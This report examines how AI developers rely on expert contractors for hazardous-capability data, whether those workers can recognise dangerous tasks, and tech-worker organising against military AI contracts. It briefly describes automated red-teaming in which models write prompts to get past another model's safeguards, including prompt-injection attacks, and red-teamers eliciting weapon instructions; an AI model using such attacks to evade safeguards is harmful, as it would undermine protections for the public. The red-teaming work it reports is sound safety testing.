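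There is less evidence about people who already have training. In Anthropic's 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, PhD-level biologists who used the model to plan dual-use work scored 0.64 on average, while those with only the internet scored 0.37. None of the plans was fully workable. No trial appears to have measured how much a model helps experts in the laboratory, though they are probably the first people a model could help do something very dangerous.

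The difference between the computer and laboratory results suggests that practical skill is still a barrier. It also means that developers need people to find out how dangerous a model is in practice. OpenAI says further laboratory trials could change its judgment of Astra. A developer can easily replace a novice who drops out of such a trial, but the specialists who design the tasks, supervise the laboratory and judge the results are harder to replace. If they withdrew, the developer would have to rely on written tests that may exaggerate the danger or miss it.

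### Models as writers, graders and red-teamers

Models already do some of the work of annotators and expert contractors. Anthropic's training data includes material that other models generated. *Deep Ignorance* used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write 1,000 biology test questions from the abstracts of scientific papers. Rathi and Radford used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether answers to medical questions were correct.

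This works best when the right answer is already written down somewhere. O'Brien and colleagues also had Claude rewrite biology papers to contain false information, hoping that training a filtered model on them would further reduce its knowledge of biological threats. Its scores on a test of that knowledge often rose instead. They suspect that the false papers still gave the model enough background to guess well. A developer can produce model-written data in almost any quantity, but may need people who know the subject to find out what a model has learned from it.

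Grading has a similar weakness. If a model overlooks an impractical yield when it writes a plan, it may well overlook the same mistake when it grades one. A vendor could have models grade most answers and send only the doubtful ones to specialists. It would then need fewer specialists, but those who remained would have more influence over the result.

Automated red-teaming has advanced further. OpenAI uses models such as GPT-Red to write prompts designed to get past another model's safeguards, then trains that model to resist them. To check that Astra, a model trained this way, had not merely learned to recognise one attacker's style, OpenAI took half the prompts in one set of tests from an attacker not used in the training. For attacks that hide instructions in material a model will read, the failure rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%.

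OpenAI has kept its human red-teamers. *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) explains that the company values outsiders because they bring specialist knowledge and are less likely to have a conflict of interest. Scientists, for example, helped test how well OpenAI's o1 models could write experimental protocols. OpenAI also uses red-teamers' discoveries to develop automated tests, so a red-teamer who finds a new weakness helps make the next round of testing less dependent on people. An automated attacker can try thousands of variations on that weakness, but it is less able to judge whether the answer it obtains would work in a laboratory.

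### Moving the work in-house or abroad

A developer could also give the work to its own staff. Anthropic did this with some of its red-teaming for Mythos 5.1, using its in-house STEM Fellows for the first time. The fellows tried to design a dangerous agent under instructions similar to the outside experts'. The model contributed a good deal, but reviewers thought the plans were only marginally feasible because of serious gaps in the practical details. The fellows said they had to draw on their own scientific knowledge to get useful answers. Employees who know the field can probably replace some outside testers.

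Models may also widen the range of people who can do specialist work. Anthropic reports an exercise in which five teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Each team paired a PhD-level biologist with someone skilled at using language models. Two teams had specialists in plant disease, and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

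The specialists noticed some things the others missed, including a conflict between several of the proposed resistance genes. Five teams are also too few to support firm conclusions. Still, if a general microbiologist with a good model can do most of a specialist's job, a vendor whose specialists refuse can ask many other people.

Developers can easily move general annotation abroad, since they already buy it from many countries. Sensitive biology work may be harder to move, and Mercor limited its biosecurity listing to people in the United States. Workers can write exercises or grade answers remotely more easily than they can run laboratory trials, which need equipment, trained supervisors and safety approval. There is no documented case of a developer moving this kind of work to another country because contractors refused it.

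### What the spending shows

No developer publishes what it spends on expert data, and there is no reliable total for the industry in 2026. Mercor paid contractors more than $2 million a day in May, which would come to at least $730 million over a year, and the higher figure on its website would double that. These sums cover law, medicine, software and other fields, and nobody has published the share that goes to work on hazardous capabilities.

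High spending shows that developers find expert data useful, but they might still manage without it. A company that spends billions on computing may pay hundreds of millions for a modest improvement. Data vendors have an interest in presenting that improvement as indispensable, so their claims deserve caution. SecureBio also has an interest in saying that the need for outside assessment grows as models become more capable, although its test results give that view some support. Developers may be inclined to conclude that a model still falls short of rare experts, because a model that could replace them would call for stricter safeguards.

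Developers are using AI for more of their own research. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* in November 2026 that its agents had completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks given to them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Anthropic, however, reported in September that it had not seen AI produce a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress, and that Mythos 5.1 was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers.

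Most of that research is done on computers, where an agent can run an experiment and see the result within hours. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5, with only high-level human guidance, trained a model that was 100 times smaller than one recently published in the journal *Science* and outperformed it. This kind of automation threatens the jobs of people who write code exercises or analyse existing data sooner than the jobs of people who produce new results in a laboratory.

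### Who is hardest to replace

General annotators are the easiest to replace, because many people can do the work and models can do a growing share of it. Biologists who write ordinary exercises come next, because thousands of others have similarly valuable knowledge. Experienced red-teamers and the people who run laboratory trials are scarcer, since their work depends on noticing what a less experienced person or an automatic grader would miss.

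Developers would find it hardest to replace people with unpublished practical knowledge or results, such as the seven academics whose 21 experimental findings made up one of OpenAI's tests. Developers can't get this knowledge from public sources, and a model can't have memorised it. OpenAI identifies unwritten laboratory know-how and troubleshooting as one of the main obstacles for a novice who wants to cause harm, so the same knowledge could help a developer measure the danger or increase it.

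Experts' advantage over AI models is shrinking, at least on tests. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on SecureBio's World-Class Bio test, which consists of open-ended questions that only a handful of specialists in the world could answer. That was about nine percentage points higher than the previous flagship, GPT-5.5. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. But SecureBio's own biologists found that GPT-5.6 Sol still needed human input because its judgment was limited. Anthropic also concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the few specialists whose expertise now limits the development of new biological weapons, because it produced few original ideas and made mistakes that took considerable expertise to catch.

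An expert's control over unpublished results is also temporary. Scientists build careers by publishing, and once a result is public, a developer can train on it without asking the scientist who produced it.

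## Can a worker tell that a task is hazardous?

Specialists who are hard to replace can slow a hazardous project only if they recognise it as one, and often they can't. Vendors tell them little about what their work is for, and the same work can make a model more dangerous or help keep it safe, depending on how the developer uses it.

### What vendors leave out

*You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), which draws on interviews with more than 30 data workers, describes how Katya joined hundreds of people writing prompts, ideal answers and grading checklists for Mercor. Managers called the developer "the client" and did not tell her whose model she was training or why. Mercor paused the project two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled.

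According to Dzieza, vendors routinely use code names for projects and keep clients anonymous. Workers who discover who the client is are not allowed to tell anyone, even colleagues on the same project. They can describe their work only in general terms, such as providing expertise in some field to improve a leading lab's models. Some are so worried about breaking these rules that they disguise even the code names in online forums, where a project called "Raven" becomes "Poe". Whatever their legal force, the confidentiality agreements discourage workers from sharing what they know about a project with each other.

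Vendors withhold information from workers to protect their clients' trade secrets, according to *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*. Secrecy can also improve safety, since a developer repairing weak safeguards in biology has good reason not to tell thousands of contractors where the weaknesses are.

Contractors also have little time to ask. Katya's second offer came at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with an onboarding call 45 minutes after she signed. On that project, managers announced new tasks half an hour ahead and everyone rushed to claim them. The Pulitzer Center's *Fuelling the AGI Hype* (2025) describes a similar race at Mindrift, another vendor, where workers applied for a project they knew only as "Elephant" by posting elephant emojis, and slow ones missed out. Anyone who stopped to ask about a project's purpose would probably lose the work to someone who didn't. Asking may not help much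 anyway. One Mercor contractor told Dzieza that polite, detailed questions on Slack drew a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes and the advice "Use your judgment".

### Projects in pieces

Vendors also divide projects so finely that few workers see the whole. One person may write a rubric, another grade it, a third write the ideal answer and a fourth explain each step towards it. Mercor also sometimes divides work between teams. In an exercise it calls "world-building", one team plays the staff of an invented company, such as a mining firm considering building data centres, and produces a hundred or more emails, forecasts and slide decks. A second team uses these documents to set problems the model can't solve, then writes rubrics for them. If a vendor organised a hazardous project this way, the first team might see only ordinary office paperwork.

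Dzieza thinks the whole system is designed to give workers as little insight as possible. But dividing work is also efficient, so workers can end up not knowing a project's purpose even when the vendor has nothing to hide.

Data workers may not be able to tell whether their work is for the military. The Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026) found that US military agencies awarded the data vendor Appen contracts worth $17 million between 2005 and 2020, some of them for Somali speech data. Ismail, a Somali refugee in Kenya, transcribed recordings for Appen at various times from 2015 to 2018. He would hear two minutes of someone talking in a market, then two minutes of someone else discussing a city's security. He and his friends asked each other what the work was for but never found out. It is still unclear whether the military received any of his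 transcripts.

Their managers often knew little more. Nine former Appen managers said the company closely guarded the details of its military work. One, who ran teams of Somali speakers, came to feel on one project that he was "part of a war somewhere" but could not get further answers. An annotator with a two-minute recording had no chance of finding out how the military would use it. Even the reporters, who had seen the contracts, could not establish whether the military used one dataset to process intercepted speech, test new equipment or train a spy plane's crew. When they asked for official records, one military unit sent 720 pages with everything blacked out.

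The same thing happened on Project Maven, the Pentagon contract that Google gave up after its staff protested. In 2017 Google sent satellite images to a crowdwork company, later called Figure Eight, whose workers labelled the objects in them. A Figure Eight account executive told The Intercept (2019) that these workers did not know they were working for Google or the military. In September 2018, months after the project became public, he said he had heard of no discontent among them. Workers could not object to a project they did not know they had joined, but ignorance was probably not the only reason for their silence, since they also had less job security than Google's engineers and no shared workplace.

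### A worker who guessed

Occasionally the content of a task reveals, or seems to reveal, its purpose. In *Done Data Work?* (Kauffman, 2026), a former worker on Amazon's Mechanical Turk recalls labelling satellite and aerial images for a requester called GeoHIVE. For several years the targets included whales, tortoises and solar panels. Then one task was to find "border crossings", and the examples showed footpaths and single tyre tracks through a desert.

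Kauffman completed a few sets, began to suspect that the client wanted to catch people rather than help them, and stopped. Kauffman and other workers then looked into GeoHIVE and found that it belonged to Maxar, a satellite company with contracts from the US Departments of Defense and Homeland Security. This made the suspicion more plausible, but Kauffman never learned what the images were for, and someone planning roads or aid deliveries could have wanted the same labels.

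This is about as close as the public record comes to a data worker refusing a task because of a hazardous capability, and it concerned surveillance. The workers seem to have been able to recognize the problem because the new task differed visibly from the old ones, they could look up the requester's name, and they could investigate together. A Mercor contractor on a code-named project usually has no name to look up and isn't allowed to discuss the project.

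### One question with three uses

Expert contractors know more about their tasks than a worker who marks tyre tracks knows about theirs. A biologist who writes a question and a model answer knows what the question is about, but may not know whether the work is hazardous.

Take a baker who writes a question about why a loaf collapsed after the dough had risen well. The baker adds the correct diagnosis and a rubric for marking other answers. A developer could use this material in three ways:

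- **To train a model.** The developer uses the question as a graded exercise, and the model becomes better at baking.
- **To test a model.** The developer keeps the question out of training, puts it to the finished model and records the score. The model learns nothing.
- **To teach a model to decline.** If the developer wanted a model that gave no baking advice, it could pair the question with a refusal and train on that. The baker's diagnosis would help it check whether the refusals still gave away useful hints.

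The baker writes the same words for the same fee in each case. If the question were about a dangerous pathogen instead of bread, training a model on a full answer could create a hazardous capability, testing the model could reveal one, and training it on a refusal could help contain one.

Knowing the client would not be enough for a worker to tell what a task is for. Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Complex Ethical Challenges of Data Annotation* (2024) describes a doctoral student, Zach Robertson, whom OpenAI paid $100 an hour to write complex questions to test ChatGPT's reasoning. OpenAI could also have trained a model on those questions. Developers also use the same suppliers for several purposes. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) quotes Anthropic's statement that workers on its data platforms choose between model outputs for training, evaluate outputs, and look for safety vulnerabilities.

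A developer can also decide later to train on its test questions. While it still uses the test, it has a strong reason not to, because high scores would then mean little, but that reason disappears once it retires the test. The law offers little protection. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) treats keeping test data separate from training data as something transparency rules might achieve in future. The closest existing rule it identifies, in the EU's AI Act, is that training data should be as free of errors as possible. That would help only if regulators counted a stray test question as an error.

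Workers also can't judge a task by how alarming it looks, as Mercor's two listings for biologists showed. The trainer who wrote *I Work in Hollywood* has gotten models to produce instructions for homemade weapons, as part of a red team that tests safety precautions. This work sounds dreadful but is probably protective, though the trainer has to rely on what the vendor says about its purpose.

The rubric is perhaps the best clue. If it awards points for declining, the work is probably for safeguards. If it awards them for practical detail, the developer could be training the model or testing it. To distinguish these uses with any confidence, a worker would need to know:

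- whether the developer will train on the work or keep it for testing, and whether that could change later;
- whether training will reward a full answer, a partial one or a refusal;
- what the model can already do, since a question it can answer reliably will teach it little;
- who will be able to use the finished model, and what filters will surround it;
- what the developer will do if a test goes badly.

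Most of these answers are not in the task. The vendor's project lead may not have them either, so someone at the developer would have to supply them, and the worker would have to trust that person.

### What studies of content warnings suggest

No study appears to have measured how well data workers recognise tasks that could endanger the public. The nearest research is about whether crowdworkers get adequate warning of tasks that could distress them, such as labelling hate speech or prompting a model to produce violent material.

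*Locating Risk* (Qian et al.) draws on interviews with 23 people who design such tasks, 16 from industry and seven from universities. Some wrote explicit warnings, while others gave only hints, such as listing "toxicity" among a task's keywords. Designers feared that a detailed warning would put workers off or influence their answers. One described telling workers that a study was collecting opinions about a computer system, without mentioning the sensitive topic. One designer said nobody at their firm would be disciplined for ignoring company guidelines, and only one described a department that checked every task before release.

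For *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2025) held separate design sessions with 15 task designers, 11 workers and three representatives of crowdwork platforms. They showed participants possible warnings and filters and asked what would work. Many workers wanted specific warnings, though some cared more about pay. The groups also had no shared idea of what needed a warning. One designer thought "sensitive" meant private information about workers, and another compared the term to Netflix's notices about nudity and violence.

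Much of this probably carries over to hazardous capabilities. If a developer tells graders that a project concerns biological weapons, some may leave and others may mark more harshly. Vague descriptions avoid both problems, and nobody is likely to punish the person who writes them. Familiarity may also make workers less attentive. One designer told Qian and colleagues that repeated exposure can be "a little numbing", and a red-teamer who reads alarming prompts every day might stop noticing an unusual one.

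Workers are the best judges of what distresses them, but they may lack the expertise to judge what endangers other people. They also find out quickly when a warning about their own well-being has failed. One worker discovered a firm personal limit only after seeing a violent clip, and several designers improved their warnings after complaints. But harm to the public might occur years later and far away, if at all, and nobody would trace it to a particular exercise. Workers and designers would get almost no chance to learn from their mistakes.

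Both studies are small and rely on what people chose to tell the researchers. Most participants in *Locating Risk* worked in the United States, and few came from large commercial operations like those that supply AI developers. Designers willing to discuss warnings may be more careful than most, so the real standard of disclosure could be lower than these studies found.

Kauffman suggests that platforms let workers tick a box to avoid projects on weapons or surveillance, just as they already exclude people who don't own an iPhone. This seems easy to do and worth trying where a client has one specific purpose, but somebody has to classify each project correctly. A platform representative told Qian and colleagues that mixed content makes this difficult and that production deadlines leave little time for thorough testing. The box would help less with work on general-purpose models, because a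 vendor could honestly decide that a dual-use biology exercise is not a weapons project and leave it unmarked.

### How many warnings would be right

Even workers who were good at recognising hazardous tasks would raise many false alarms, because most tasks are harmless. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 tasks are hazardous, and that workers flag 70% of the hazardous tasks and 5% of the harmless ones. They would flag 70 tasks correctly and 495 wrongly, so only about 12% of their flags would be right.

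Two changes could improve on this. Developers could tell workers what each task is for, which might let them flag 90% of the hazardous tasks and only 1% of the others. Or a second expert could read every flagged task, confirming 90% of the correct flags and 10% of the false ones. These rates are invented, but they show which changes matter most.

| Arrangement | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Hazardous tasks missed |
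|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers alone | 70 | 495 | 12% | 30 |
| Workers spot more hazards, with as many false alarms | 90 | 495 | 15% | 10 |
| Workers raise fewer false alarms, but spot no more hazards | 70 | 99 | 41% | 30 |
| Disclosure improves both | 90 | 99 | 48% | 10 |
| Second reader, without disclosure | 63 | about 50 | 56% | 37 |
| Disclosure and a second reader | 81 | about 10 | 89% | 19 |

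Reducing false alarms greatly raises the share of flags that are correct, while spotting more hazards barely changes it, because there are 99 harmless tasks for every hazardous one. So the most useful thing a developer could tell workers may be why an alarming task is harmless, provided this is true. Misleading reassurance would be worse than saying nothing. If a vendor described every project as safety work, workers might flag only 40% of the hazardous tasks and 1% of the rest. The share of correct flags would rise to 29%, but 60 of every 100 hazardous tasks would get through instead of 30.

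The second reader also needs to know more about a task than the first, because the same tasks will confuse an outside biologist who sees only the same question and rubric. If that reader wrongly confirmed half of the false flags instead of a tenth, only 20% of the confirmed flags would be right.

Whether 12% is good enough depends on what happens after a worker flags a task. If workers refuse every task they flag, seven out of eight refusals stop harmless work. If a flag only prompts a closer look, 12% is useful, since a flagged task is 12 times as likely to be hazardous as one picked at random. At 15 minutes a task and $100 an hour, having an expert check the 565 flagged tasks would cost about $14,000, compared with $250,000 for all 10,000.

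The false alarms would also fall disproportionately on safeguard work. Suppose that 300 of the 9,900 harmless tasks are safeguard work that looks just as alarming as the hazardous tasks, so workers flag 70% of them. If they flag 3% of everything else, they raise 498 false flags, almost the same number as before, but 210 of those are on safeguard tasks. If each flag were a refusal, workers would turn down 70% of the safeguard work and only 3% of the other harmless tasks.

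Workers' flags are more reliable where hazardous tasks are common. If one task in five on a specialist biosecurity project were hazardous, 78% of the original workers' flags would be correct. If only one task in a thousand were hazardous, as might be the case across a vendor's whole business, about 1% of their flags would be correct. One platform representative suggested telling workers how likely they are to meet disturbing content, such as "1 in 100". A similar estimate for hazardous tasks would help workers decide how seriously to take their suspicions, but someone would first have to know how common those tasks are.

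Flags from many workers on the same project would be better evidence than a single flag. If 40 people each judged one task independently, a harmless project would produce about two flags and an entirely hazardous one about 28. Splitting up the work removes most of this advantage. If only four of the 40 saw a part that revealed the hazard, the hazardous project would produce about five flags, and roughly one harmless project in 20 would produce five or more by chance. To notice the difference, someone would have to collect flags from the whole project. The vendor could do that easily, but its confidentiality terms discourage workers from doing so themselves.

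## What data workers and technology employees have won by organizing

Workers who agree that a project is dangerous still have to get the developer to change it. No group of data workers is known to have tried this over a hazardous capability. But data workers and technology employees have organized over other issues, and the results give some idea of how a developer would respond.

Data workers have campaigned mainly over pay, health and job security, and many have lost their jobs during these campaigns. Google's own employees have campaigned over the company's military contracts, winning a dispute in 2018 and losing a similar one in 2026. Some are now trying to form a union at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, and want the union to negotiate a right to refuse work.

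### Nairobi and Dublin

Some of the earliest organising took place in Nairobi among content moderators, who review violent or abusive posts and often work for the same vendors as annotators. In 2019 Daniel Motaung tried to unionise Facebook moderators at the outsourcing firm Sama, which dismissed him. In early 2023 Sama gave up content moderation and laid off about 260 moderators, and Facebook's owner, Meta, moved the work to another contractor. That May, more than 150 people who had worked on Facebook, TikTok or ChatGPT voted to form the African Content Moderators Union.

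The former Sama moderators could no longer strike, so more than 180 of them sued Meta and its contractors. In 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that they could sue Meta in Kenya, but it did not decide the case itself. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that the case was still going on in May 2025 and that moderators had just launched a union alliance covering nine countries.

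Kenya's Data Labelers Association speaks for annotators. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, is the former annotator who developed post-traumatic stress. Koebler reports that the association wants better pay and benefits, mental-health care, and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. In February 2026 it held one of its largest events so far, in a Nairobi park, to sign up members and help them tell their stories. One speaker urged the crowd to fight for the environment as well as for labour rights, so members hear about causes beyond their own working conditions. Looser non-disclosure agreements would make it easier for annotators to discuss a suspicious project with each other.

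Employees in Ireland have firmer legal protection when they strike. Staff at Covalen, which moderates content and labels data for Meta in Dublin, went on strike over job cuts in January 2026. A strike gives workers little leverage against job cuts, because the employer already wants less of their labour.

### Google's raters

The best-documented campaign by American annotators took place at GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi. GlobalLogic supplies Google with "raters", who grade and rewrite answers from Gemini, Google's family of AI models. In 2025 generalist raters started at $16 an hour. "Super raters", who usually had a master's degree or a doctorate, got $20 or more for much the same work. People hired through staffing agencies earned about two-thirds as much as their colleagues.

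On January 21, 2025, members of the Alphabet Workers Union used GlobalLogic's internal social channels to send all 1,800 raters a survey about pay and conditions. Two weeks later, GlobalLogic banned the use of those channels during working hours. Ricardo Levario, one of the organisers, complained to Hitachi. GlobalLogic's head of human resources replied at 8:59 on a Monday morning, and Levario had lost his job by 1 p.m.

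Union membership then tripled, but GlobalLogic fired at least two more people. One had posted a recording of his own disciplinary meeting to a private chat for union members. The other had warned colleagues that taking on management duties could affect their ability to join the union. In April the raters published a letter demanding fairer pay and more job security. WIRED reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic had since dismissed more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI products, in at least two rounds and without warning. Internal documents seen by WIRED suggested that the company was using raters to train a system to grade answers automatically.

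It is hard to say how much retaliation contributed to those dismissals, since hundreds of raters had already lost their jobs early in 2025 and automation would have reduced the need for them anyway. Either way, the campaign had less leverage because GlobalLogic was already finding ways to do without the work the raters were threatening to withhold.

They also had trouble finding anyone obliged to negotiate with them. Google told Fraizer that Hitachi employed the raters and was responsible for their conditions. A union organiser estimated that Google used as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors, so raters would probably have to bargain with each contractor separately. If they won at one, Google could cancel that contract. The federal labour board might have ruled on the firings, but it had too few members to function.

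The Alphabet Workers Union has done better elsewhere, even though Alphabet, Google's parent company, does not recognise it for bargaining. In January 2023 another vendor, Appen, raised the pay of Google's raters to between $14 and $14.50 an hour after the union took their case to Google. Google could grant the raise at little cost, and the press could easily explain why people who trained Google's products should earn more.

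In 2023 Ed Stackhouse, a rater at Appen, wrote to the US Congress that raters had so little time to check each answer that Google's chatbot could become dangerous. He was worried about errors rather than hazardous capabilities, and the remedy, more time per answer, would also improve raters' working conditions. None of these campaigns by data workers demanded a limit on a model's capabilities.

### Project Maven

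Google's employees had more success in 2018 opposing Project Maven, the Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. Over 4,000 of them signed petitions against it, according to Gadget Review's *Google DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Over Military AI Contracts*, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it ran out the following year. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, and for surveillance that violated international norms.

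Some employees also refused to do specific work. That June, Bloomberg reported that nine engineers in Google's cloud division had declined to build an "air gap", which isolates computers from other networks. Google needed the feature to win sensitive government contracts. It postponed the feature but eventually built such a service. The engineers' refusal is probably the closest the technology industry has come to the kind that advocates imagine for expert contractors. The engineers were few, respected and hard to replace, and their managers had given them one recognisable task with an obvious purpose.

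Giving up Maven also cost Google little. The contract was reportedly worth at least $9 million initially, although executives hoped it would lead to much more, and Alphabet's revenue that year was over $130 billion. The principles may have cost Google more than the lost contract did. Later in 2018, the company dropped out of bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would comply with the principles and partly because it lacked some of the necessary government certifications.

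Google's employees changed what Google did, as they had asked, but they did not stop the use of AI in drone warfare. The Pentagon continued Project Maven with other contractors, including Palantir, a data-analysis company.

### The Pentagon agreement of 2026

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI models on classified networks for "any lawful" purpose. The agreement says the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no veto over lawful government decisions and requires Google to help adjust the models' safety filters when the government asks. Close to 600 employees signed a letter opposing the deal. Google went ahead with it, and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military.

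*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports what current and former employees said had changed since 2018. Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven, pointed to the layoffs and promises of automation that have made tech workers less secure. She added that Google had learned from Maven to control internal communication, and had closed many of its mailing lists and its internal social network. Google never clearly told employees about the Pentagon negotiations, so some did not know that there was a deal or a letter against it.

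Participation was lower than in 2018. The letter had about 1,000 signatures by early May, according to a DeepMind researcher. Alphabet had roughly 85,000 employees in early 2018 and about 190,000 in 2026, so the share who signed fell from nearly 5% to about 0.5%. Employees had also seen Google fire about 50 people in April 2024 after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to Israel.

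Google also had much more to lose by giving in to its employees. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms, and the Pentagon responded by labelling it a "supply chain risk" and ordering military contractors to stop using its products. A judge later called this "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", but Google could not count on a court ruling in its favor. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar terms, so Google could say it was only doing what its competitors did. The Pentagon could also manage without any one supplier.

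In *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a DeepMind researcher said that staff had never had very direct leverage. Instead, they pointed out a problem and tried to make a controversial project more trouble than it was worth. On this view, Google gave up a small contract in 2018 to keep its staff happy, but in 2026 it would have had to risk punishment by the US government to satisfy a much smaller share of them. The stakes probably mattered more than the number of signatures, though Google has not explained its reasoning and most accounts of lost leverage come from disappointed campaigners.

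The products also differed. Maven was one system for one customer, so an engineer could refuse to work on it and move to another project. The 2026 agreement covers general-purpose models. An engineer who improves Gemini's reasoning improves it for the Pentagon as well as for hospitals and students, and would have to stop working on Gemini altogether to avoid helping the military. Biologists who write dual-use exercises have the same difficulty.

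Google could still turn down a project with one clear military purpose. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but Bloomberg found that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

Public anger had some effect on OpenAI. Its Pentagon deal led some customers to boycott ChatGPT and at least one senior employee to resign. Chief executive Sam Altman then apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. A boycott adds to the damage from a resignation by taking away customers, but the public cannot boycott a data vendor.

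### Turner's attempt to find one irreplaceable person

In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, research scientist Alex Turner (2026) describes trying to stop the Pentagon deal from inside. He thought Google would not care if 100 research engineers resigned, because AI teams depend on a few stars, but that ten of the right people, or even one, might be enough. He settled on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project, who had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons.

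Turner and a few friends collected about 250 signatures in a day or two on a petition asking Dean to do everything he could to stop such a deal. In March Dean and other AI researchers signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. The New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a contract after protests in 2018, and that the brief had added to their concerns. A protest can therefore make a company look like an unreliable supplier years later. But the deal still went ahead, and became public less than six weeks after that report.

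Turner also gave executives an alternative to the Pentagon's terms. He spent part of his holiday writing a 25-page framework that would have required human control over each use of force, banned AI profiling of people not already under investigation, and set up a seven-person body to review military contracts. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Turner sent it to them and followed up for weeks, but as far as he knows they never evaluated it. He resigned after Google signed, without another job lined up.

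Dean stayed at the time. Turner infers that he never threatened to leave, because the agreement contains no binding limits on weapons or surveillance. The inference is fairly weak, because Google could have decided that refusing the Pentagon would do it more harm than losing even its chief scientist. Dean did leave in the summer, with three other leading researchers, to start a company. Google clearly valued them, since its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, tried over several meetings to keep them, but there is no public sign that they left because of the Pentagon deal. Nobody has yet tested whether one irreplaceable person could stop a contract by threatening to resign.

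Turner's theory fits the finding that developers depend heavily on a few specialists for some biological tests. But Dean could speak directly to the chief executive. A virologist who contracts with a vendor may be just as hard to replace and still have no way to tell anyone at the developer why they are leaving.

### Liguori and the lifetime gag

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, lost the argument over military contracts but won a different one. She worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently and knew nothing about Project Nimbus when she joined in 2023. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that she began campaigning against it when she returned from maternity leave in August 2025. She wrote to her colleagues and asked to discuss the contract at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She also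 posted news articles in internal channels, and says that those with the word "genocide" were deleted for aggressive language. Google has said that its work for Israel is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military tasks.

The Pentagon agreement was the last straw for Liguori, who stopped working the day after the news, using sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned in October (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). In her resignation letter, she objected to more than the military contracts, arguing that racing to deploy AI agents in present circumstances would do more harm than good. Biddle contrasts her with a wave of other researchers who have resigned over fears that AI might turn against humanity. Some employees have therefore left over what models may become able to do, but they left individually, and their departures are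 not known to have stopped any project.

Liguori also published the clause in her contract that barred DeepMind's researchers from ever criticising the company. She risked being sued for speaking to reporters. Some of her former colleagues checked their own contracts and began to protest. According to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026), they said the clause could suppress warnings about AI risks as well as criticism of Google.

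Google conceded in a little over two weeks. It said that new employees would no longer face such restrictions after leaving, and an executive told UK staff that it would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticised the company. By December it was also looking at amending existing contracts. A promise not to enforce a clause is weaker than removing it, and this one does not cover vendors' contractors. Still, it removes an obstacle to reporting, and Liguori won it when she no longer had any work to withhold.

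### The DeepMind union drive

DeepMind's London staff began trying to unionise after February 2025, when Alphabet deleted its pledge not to use AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. The Pentagon agreement made the campaign more urgent. In early May 2026 the Communication Workers Union announced that 98% of its voting members at DeepMind had backed a bid for recognition. Only union members voted, and the union did not say how many there were. The staff asked Google to recognise that union and Unite on behalf of about 1,000 people, and gave the company ten working days to reply.

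Nolan reports that they wanted Google to stop supplying AI to the US and Israeli militaries and to restore the deleted pledge. They also asked for an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse to work on projects on moral grounds. The union spoke of "research strikes", in which staff would stop work on core products such as Gemini. No other frontier AI lab had a union, so the staff had no existing agreement to use as a model.

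Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily on May 20 but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks went badly. John Chadfield, the Communication Workers Union's national officer for technology, told WIRED that Google had left the talks to its human resources and labour relations staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to both supporters and opponents of a union.

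On November 12 the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that settles disputes over union recognition in Britain. They want the committee to confirm that they have enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises WIRED's report. Google would have to respect the result. Stan's *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (2026) reports that Google is letting a third union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces.

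No ballot date had been announced by December 1, when organisers told Steinhorn (*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, 2026) that they expected one soon. They said 1,200 staff were eligible and hoped that more than half would vote. The unions need a majority only of those who vote, so if 600 people voted, 301 votes would be enough.

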